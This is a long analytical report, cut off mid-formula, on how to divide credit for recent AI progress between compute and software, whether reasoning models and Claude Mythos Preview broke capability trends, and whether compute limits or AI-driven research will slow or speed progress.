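Compute gets 35 of the 60 points, or 58%, and the method gets the other 42%. Separately, the two changes would have added a total of only 30 points, so the other 30 come from combining them. The decomposition splits that joint gain equally between the two changes. The equal split is a convention for sharing credit fairly, and no experiment could show that it is right.

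The result also depends on the scale. In the 1,000-fold example, the Shapley method gives compute 55% of the credit when applied to raw units and 67% when applied to logarithms.

### Shares for one year of progress

The shares below were calculated for this report from published growth rates, not taken from a study. Dividing Epoch AI's 5-fold yearly growth in training compute by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar leaves about 3.36-fold for higher spending, including longer runs. If software improves 3-fold a year, the natural logarithms of the three growth rates are 0.40 for chips, 1.21 for spending and 1.10 for software. Each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the total, 2.71.

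| Software progress a year | Cheaper chips | Spending and longer runs | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 50-fold | 7% | 22% | 71% |

The 3-fold rate is the rounded estimate by Ho and colleagues. The other three rates are Anson Ho's more recent best guess and the two ends of his 80% interval. Software contributes more than compute if it improves more than 5-fold a year, and his interval extends well above and below that rate.

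No other input affects the split as much. If software improves 3-fold a year, raising compute growth from 4-fold to 6-fold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, lowers software's share only from 44% to 38%. Uncertainty about chip prices affects the division of credit between chips and spending, but not software's share.

Cheaper chips have a small share in every row, so hardware's contribution to recent progress came mostly from companies buying more of it. Algorithms in the strict sense may not have a much larger share than cheaper chips, because "software" here includes better data. If data accounts for about two-thirds of software progress, as in Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, the share for algorithms is about 14% at the 3-fold rate and 20% at the 10-fold rate.

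Treating data as a separate source of progress, as Beren Millidge proposes, can count some growth twice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year. That growth is already included in the fivefold growth in compute, since training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Only improvements in data quality belong under software.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes another way to count a gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' top speed, buys more chips and finds that connecting them cuts utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who estimates training compute at 60% utilisation has already counted it as hardware.

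Byrnes also works through a case in which spending fell. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and seven years later a public project called nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests, as a rough guess, that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering for the particular chips and 8-fold from better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the saving, learning methods for 25%, engineering for 14% and data for 33%. By this estimate, software and data account for most of the saving in reproducing an old result, but building the best model of the year also takes far more spending.

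### Estimates from text and image models

Ho and colleagues estimate that software gains since 2014 amount to 22,000-fold and that training compute grew about a million-fold, which together make effective compute 22 billion times larger. They attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth to compute. Epoch AI, summarizing the work, describes the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute, which would be a third of the total. Calculating from Ho and colleagues' round numbers gives software a somewhat larger share, 42%, since a million-fold increase is 6 tenfold steps and a 22,000-fold increase is 4.3.

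The team also ran a Shapley decomposition on its fitted formula, dividing the fall in text-prediction error between bigger models, more data and algorithms that use each more efficiently. Bigger models and more data together accounted for 60% to 95% of the fall, and algorithms for the remaining 5% to 40%. This gives algorithms less credit than the logarithmic account does, partly because it measures falls in error between particular pairs of models instead of multiples of compute.

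The algorithmic share also shrank over time. It was 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM (a type of recurrent network), but only 7% between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because growth in spending on compute outpaced algorithmic progress. They do not think algorithmic progress had slowed, because their data showed no clear drop in its rate after 2018.

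Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same method to image recognition and found algorithms and compute about equally important. Algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair of models, and compute for about 30% to 55%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years here too.

Because compute and methods improved together in both periods, neither fit can cleanly separate them, however carefully the analyst averages over orders.

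### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gave compute a much larger share. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They corrected each score for guessing and converted it into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of questions answered correctly. This stretches out the ends of the scale, where a percentage point is harder to gain. Their formula was:

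log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures software progress that all developers share. It rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so the rise is equivalent to a 7.5-fold compute saving (10^(0.69/0.79)). The middles of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the saving is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

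The developer term is the "secret sauce" of the title. It allows for the possibility that some companies have better software than others, which partly answers Parker Whitfill's objection to earlier estimates. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues used the formula to explain why the top-scoring model in their last period outscored the top-scoring model in their first. The table gives the contributions in log-odds. The middle column comes from a check that excluded models whose size and data were guessed by outsiders, and the last column compares the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

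| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement of 2.5 from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and on that basis state that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation, and nearly half is unrelated to compute, date or developer.

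Software contributed far more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. However, some of the reduction relies on compute spent on larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original, and Minitron's compute figure leaves out the larger model's training.

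### Why this result differs from Ho's

Mertens and colleagues' estimate of software progress, 3.5-fold a year, is close to Ho and colleagues' 3-fold. The two teams disagree about how much compute grew. Mertens and colleagues put the increase at 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which were released about a year and a half apart. At fivefold a year, compute would have grown about 13-fold over that period.

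Part of the gap comes from the starting point. Llama 2 led the first period only because that period's data left out GPT-4, which was released a few months earlier with about 26 times as much training compute.

The figure for GPT-4.5 matters more. It is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, and comes from a website that estimates the size of undisclosed models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, with low precision. Assuming 40% utilisation, the ranges of chip numbers and training days behind Epoch AI's cost estimate imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is higher but still far below the website's figure. The website's figure is also about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run.

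On a logarithmic scale, 5,000-fold growth in compute and a 7.5-fold gain from software give compute 81% of the credit. With the lower compute figures for GPT-4.5, growth was between 80-fold and 720-fold, and compute's share falls to between 69% and 77%. This correction is rough, because changing the compute figures would also change the fitted formula.

The check with DeepSeek-V3 avoids the website's guesses but assumes 10^25.8 FLOP, although the model is not on Epoch AI's list of those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula gives the higher figure if all 671 billion of the model's weights count, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times as much as Llama 2 and a smaller increase than the 7.5-fold gain from software. The contributions in the DeepSeek-V3 column also add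 up to 1.2, while the paper prints a total of 2.5 and the two scores imply 1.8.

The software estimate is also uncertain. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The study also excludes the models that benefited most from new post-training methods. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models back, compute was still the main driver at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Their evidence supports the claim that compute was the main driver among conventional models up to early 2025, but not a figure as precise as 80% or 90%.

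### Compute first or software first

The view that compute matters most is older than today's chatbots. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds the programs back. In chess, the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human knowledge of the game. Sutton gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

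Sutton's argument is about which research works best over decades, so it does not imply any particular split of the credit in a single year. Methods are also essential to it, because search and learning let a program use more computation. Sutton was thinking of the steadily falling cost of computing, which explains only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. The rest depends on budgets, which could stop growing even if chips keep improving.

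People who give software the most credit point to small models that beat large ones. Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* cites Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the weights. The difference in size exaggerates the saving in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B.

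GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is a better example. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are counted, so OpenAI seems to have found its better methods partly by spending more on chips.

The highest software estimates, MIRI's 16-fold to 60-fold a year, would give software 63% to 72% of the credit. These estimates also cover only "catch-up" progress, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, rather than progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues also found that software contributed most to catch-up progress, so it matters more for judging when a rival or a criminal could copy today's best model than for judging who will build the next one.

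### Whether the split means anything

A third view is that the question has no good answer, because compute and software depend on each other. Better methods achieve little without chips to run them on, and more chips would have helped less if the field still used LSTMs. Ho and colleagues make a version of this point about the transformer. They estimate its gain at about 7-fold, a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, but add that this may be too low if the transformer also made large amounts of compute worth buying.

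Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves relating error to training compute for LSTMs and transformers. On those curves, raising compute from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP lowers an LSTM's error from 5.26 to 3.23 and a transformer's from 4.70 to 2.68. The extra compute lowers error by about 2.03 for either design, and switching from an LSTM to a transformer lowers it by about 0.56 at either scale. The two causes hardly interact, and a Shapley decomposition attributes 78% of the total reduction to compute and 22% to the transformer.

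Measured as a saving in compute, though, the same switch is worth about 200 times as much in the larger run. Whether compute and the transformer depend on each other is therefore partly a matter of units. (The LSTM figure at 10^22 FLOP is an extrapolation.)

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their curves that growth in compute could account for much of the steady gain that earlier studies credited to new ideas. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and some methods save more compute in larger runs.

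A rough calculation shows how much credit this could shift from software to compute. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues suggest for a run of 10^16 FLOP is 37% of their 3,360-fold total for 2023, so the other 63% appeared only because runs had grown. If the same proportion applies to software's 41% share in the 3-fold row, 15% would have arrived without any growth in compute, and the other 26% depended on both software and compute. Crediting all of that 26% to compute raises its share from 59% to 85%, while splitting it equally raises compute's share to 72%.

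These figures depend on a pattern from 2012 to 2023 still holding. The experiments behind them also did not test the effect of better data, which may be the largest part of software progress.

Conversely, software may deserve some of the 45% share credited to spending, if developers raised their budgets because transformers, introduced in 2017, made large runs worthwhile. Growth rates can't show how much, because they don't reveal what developers would have spent without transformers.

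The complementarity argument therefore shows that neither "hardware" nor "algorithms" can be assigned a single percentage of the credit. How much progress would slow if training compute stopped growing is still a well-defined question, as is how much it would slow if researchers found no new methods. The two answers need not add up to 100%, since each can include the gain that depends on both together. Forethought treats scale-dependent methods as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research would not work unless governments also limited compute, because developers could keep getting more out of their existing methods.

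## Checking the capability record for breakthroughs

Yearly growth rates are averages, so they don't show whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones. To look for a breakthrough, an analyst extends the trend line of earlier models and measures how far above it a new model lies. Dividing that gap by the line's slope gives the new model's lead in months or years.

Later models show whether the new one was an outlier, a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. One model isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the test usually produces a result months too late to serve as a warning.

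### The transformer in years of progress

Epoch AI estimates that the transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress and the Chinchilla correction 8 to 16 months. The transformer figure comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7. That equals 2.8 halvings, each of which took a little over eight months.

A year of algorithmic progress amounts to less than a year of overall AI progress, because compute grows too. If software improves 3-fold a year and training compute grows 5-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 7-fold gain equals less than nine months of AI progress, and Chinchilla's gain equals about three to six months. The table applies these rates to three estimates of the transformer's gain from earlier sections.

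| Estimated gain from the transformer | Years of software progress | Years of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 20-fold to 50-fold (Sanderson and colleagues) | 2.7–3.6 | 1.1–1.4 |
| 352-fold, at 2023 compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI warns that its statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of a single innovation, and the spread in the table supports this. The gain from the transformer also took time to arrive, as OpenAI's GPT-2 came almost two years after the first transformer. An advance worth a year or two of progress, adopted over a couple of years, looks like a somewhat steeper slope rather than a leap.

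### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

The best evidence of a break concerns reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this break on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined maths index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The team fitted each curve to the early models only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. This is a stricter test than finding the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can match past scores closely and still forecast badly.

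On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best overall forecasts. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so progress could still be speeding up.

WeirdML showed no break. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared models for. The WeirdML record also includes only about a year of models from before the change, so the test might have missed a break. The three measures that show a break focus heavily on maths and programming, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

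Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The table extends the older trend to later dates and shows each model's lead over it.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Older line | Months ahead of older line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 |
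| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 35 |

The level jumped and the slope changed. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate, and the gap has widened since. But o1-mini alone would not have proved a break, because it fell inside the 90% range around the older line, which ran from about 127 to 138 at the time. Three months later, o1 fell well outside that range.

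Dating the break is harder than detecting it. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. Part of the disagreement may come from fitting two lines that have to meet, since a sudden jump in September 2024 would then make the estimated break earlier. The two lines in the September 2026 analysis, if extended backwards, cross in February 2024, when no reasoning model was on the market.

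If a breakthrough is one new method that moves capability well off its trend, reasoning models are the closest example in the recent record, but they don't fit perfectly. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write long chains of thought, and spending more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. The trend's slope more than doubled, but the frontier still rose through a dozen releases over the next 21 months, mostly a few points at a time.

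### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic scored it on a private version of the ECI built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then split the scores of its own leading models into an earlier and a later period and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

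The measured acceleration depended on where the analysis split the data. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Taken literally, the higher ratio means that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months. But that later line is based on just two models, so an error in either score directly changes its slope. Todd compares the scores themselves in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and gets a smaller jump, about six months of progress in two.

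There are several possible explanations, and they have different implications for what comes next.

Anthropic may have trained a much larger model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, that could explain most of the jump. Under the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a fivefold increase in compute produces almost six months of normal progress. An increase that large brings later progress forward but is hard to repeat every two months.

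Anthropic's own explanation is a research advance. It interviewed the people involved and credits the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check whether the advance came from one large idea or several small ones.

A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, which had been ahead on the public index. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's break is the same one that reasoning models brought to OpenAI, a year later. Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this view. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about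 22 points a year from then to Fable 5.

The jump may also be partly chance or a product of the chosen benchmarks. Todd cites outside estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's public index. The trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 that week, which would put the model about five weeks ahead of trend and well within the usual scatter. The estimates come from converting Anthropic's private scores to the public scale, so they are not an independent measurement. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long-task benchmarks, which would favour its own models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software than their general ability predicts.

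### Where later models landed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 in May. Both fit Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 a year, close to the rate before the jump. Anthropic concluded that its frontier had jumped once and then continued to advance at its earlier rate.

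By November that reading looked less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). METR argued that a single jump could not explain the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit it quite well. Outsiders will find it difficult to choose between these fits because METR could publish very little of the underlying data. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but that result doesn't settle the question either.

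The public index shows no sign of a second break as of early autumn. Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5 when the trend line was at 162.0, and no model beat it in July or the first half of August. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* then reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, both within the range the trend line projects for September. But the projected range is wide. A model released in mid-November would have had to score above 174, about five months ahead of trend, to fall outside it, so a real jump of three or four months could easily go unnoticed.

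Anthropic may have sped up while the industry's frontier kept advancing at its 2024 rate. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders without affecting the frontier until it overtakes them. Its rate of improvement then becomes the frontier's rate.

### How the units affect the answer

The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

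C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. The method therefore treats the rise from 88% to 95% as the same amount of progress as the rise from 50% to 73%. The test results don't require this, because a curve with a different shape could fit about as well. It would keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, and those distances determine whether the trend shows a break.

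Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the time horizon. Steady linear progress on the index therefore appears as exponential growth in the time horizon. In early 2026, the horizon rose from about five hours to 12, a larger gain in hours than all the progress before it.

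Another problem is that most of the tests in Anthropic's index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few hard ones determine its score. The 95% interval in the June update ran from 156.2 to 162.8, a range equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate and nearly as wide as the jump itself. Adding or dropping a few hard tests can make a break appear or disappear, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

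An index can also rise smoothly when individual skills improve unevenly, because it averages over them. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 combines 170 in maths with 164 in software, and the lower-ranked Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software. The difference between the index and a single skill was more serious for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found it a major advance at turning software flaws into working attacks, but the outside estimates of its score on the public index were roughly on trend.

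### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in single skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the GPT-3 family, for instance, accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then rose sharply.

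Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if the whole answer is right, so steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a ten-digit answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

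Later work has been more favorable to the original claim. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training error instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a certain point, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models directly on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without such training. In the best cases, they could predict the jump in performance for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

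Even if sudden jumps in capability are a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring, risk can still rise suddenly, because many harmful acts are all-or-nothing too. An attack that needs ten steps in a row fails if any step fails, so steady gains on each step can raise an attacker's chance of success from almost none to good over a short stretch of the trend. Partial-credit scores would help evaluators see this rise coming, but only if they measured the right steps.

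### Five transformers in six months

The size of past breakthroughs also affects how much warning to expect. One informal calculation from 2025 supposed that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe by itself until it could do tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. The best systems could then do tasks that take a person about two hours, and that length was doubling every six months. At that rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take ten doublings, or five years. If the transformer was worth about a year of progress, getting there within six months would take five advances of that size. The calculation put the chance of this at about 3%.

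The six months passed without it, but the inputs have changed a lot. By early 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours. Todd estimates 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but this figure is rough because METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours. From 40 hours, the remaining gap is 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At the old pace, three transformer-sized advances would now close the gap, instead of five. Without any breakthrough, it would close in about two years if the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the rate implied by a gain of 14 ECI points a year.

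The other inputs were uncertain from the start. The transformer was worth from nine months to more than two years of progress, depending on which estimate of the gain is right. The 2,000-hour threshold was a guess, and it did not account for people who use AI to do harm. A large cyberattack might also consist of many tasks that each take far less than 2,000 hours.

Progress in one field can also jump much further than general ability. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, represented at least five years of progress in its field by the same calculation. An advance of that size in programming could matter more than several advances like the transformer, because programming is a large part of AI research.

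## Judging whether progress will slow down or speed up

A forecaster who extends the current trend assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing at the same rate. Training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year for long, because the supplies of chips, power and money grow more slowly. But AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, and that could speed up software progress even if compute growth slows.

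### How long training runs can outgrow the chip supply

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute grew. The largest training run must therefore either double its share of new chips each year or grow more slowly. The table starts from an invented share of 2%.

| Years from now | Size of largest run | New chip capacity | Share taken by the run |
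|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 | 8% |
| 3 | 125 | 15.6 | 16% |

In under six years, one training run would need every new chip in the world. If its share of new chips stayed at 2% instead, the run would be 15.6 times as large after three years and would take more than five years to grow 125-fold.

The squeeze is milder if we compare training runs with all the chips in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that their total computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run's share would rise 3.5-fold in three years instead of 8-fold.

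Developers also have some room to scale up training, since Colossus 2 could repeat the largest known training run in about ten days. But they need the same chips to serve users and do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Developers may run out of money before they run out of chips. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $1.1 billion. In three years, a run 125 times as large would cost more than $40 billion, even if chips became 3.3 times cheaper for the same work. That is about what Anthropic now spends on all its compute in a year. Developers also can't make runs much longer. Run length has grown 1.53-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-day run would become a 358-day run in three years, so its methods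 would be about a year old when it finished.

In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI concluded that scaling could probably continue to the end of the decade. It projected training runs of about 10^29 FLOP, on clusters that cost more than $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI thought developers could get enough electricity by adding gas and solar generation and by splitting a run between sites. It expected the stock of public human-written text to last until about 2027, after which developers would rely more on synthetic data.

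Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* identified two bottlenecks in chip manufacturing: high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. It estimated that factories could supply 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. Even 20 million would have 13 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

These studies show what is physically possible, but not that anyone will pay for it and get permission to build it. A training run of 10^29 FLOP would be 200 times the size of Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4's size now, developers would reach it in early 2030 if training compute grew fivefold a year, or in the second half of 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold. Local opposition could add to the delay. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that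 Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

If software kept improving at the same rate, slower growth in compute would only partly slow AI progress. But developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. In their 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what follows if software progress depends on compute in this way.

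In one model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute. Compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under this model, that pattern implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

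Slower compute growth would have a large effect on AI progress. METR's measured time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would drop to 57% of its old value (ln 2.5 / ln 5), and the time horizon's doubling time would rise to about 230 days. If software progress instead continued at the rate Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate, about 3.6-fold a year, the doubling time would be about 173 days. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 27-fold in the first case and 80-fold in the second, compared with 330-fold on the current trend.

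The three researchers used OpenAI's compute projections and found that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued. This result depends on an assumption that rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If AI can replace the human part of research, progress need not slow as much as compute growth does.

The largest known training run hardly grew after early 2025, yet capabilities kept rising, so progress cannot depend only on the size of the final training run. But developers' total compute grew quickly over the same period, about fourfold at OpenAI in 2025. The proportional model could still be right if the relevant compute includes experiments and reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet seen what happens to progress when a developer's total compute stops growing.

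### Sutskever and the case for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects scaling to disappoint for a different reason. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, this time with very large computers. He doubted that making everything 100 times bigger would transform the models, because they generalise from what they have learned much worse than people do.

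The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising at about 14 points a year in 2026, and no publicly known method looks like a replacement for those developers were using when Sutskever spoke. Anyone who took his remarks to predict an early plateau would have been badly wrong.

His narrower claim was that existing methods would keep improving for a while and then fall short of a system that learns as well as a person. Benchmarks with clear answers are a poor test of that claim. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met the standard for its employees, which is at least compatible with his claim. The year's results are evidence against the view that progress needed a new paradigm to continue, but they don't show whether it will need one later.

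### How AI research could feed on itself

AI systems could also supply the new ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would keep accelerating its own improvement while the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would make models more capable, and those models would find further improvements. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Some improvements can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from a training collection or correcting the mistake that Chinchilla fixed.

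Economists compare the effect of more research with the increasing difficulty of finding improvements using a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no duplicated work. When its efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, this extra research more than makes up for the increasing difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

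In this simple case, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a nine-month doubling, which is close to the historical pace.

| Returns, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 months | 21 | 49 | 114 |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.07 | 9 months | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 2.52 | 9 months | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

If r is 2.52, an infinite series of doublings would fit into about 26 months, so progress would have to hit some physical limit before then. If r is 1.07, the same series would take about 17 years. Progress would still be accelerating, but for the first few years it would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend.

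### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple model assumes that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would match a leading researcher. His model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

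The level of AI technology, A, grows according to:

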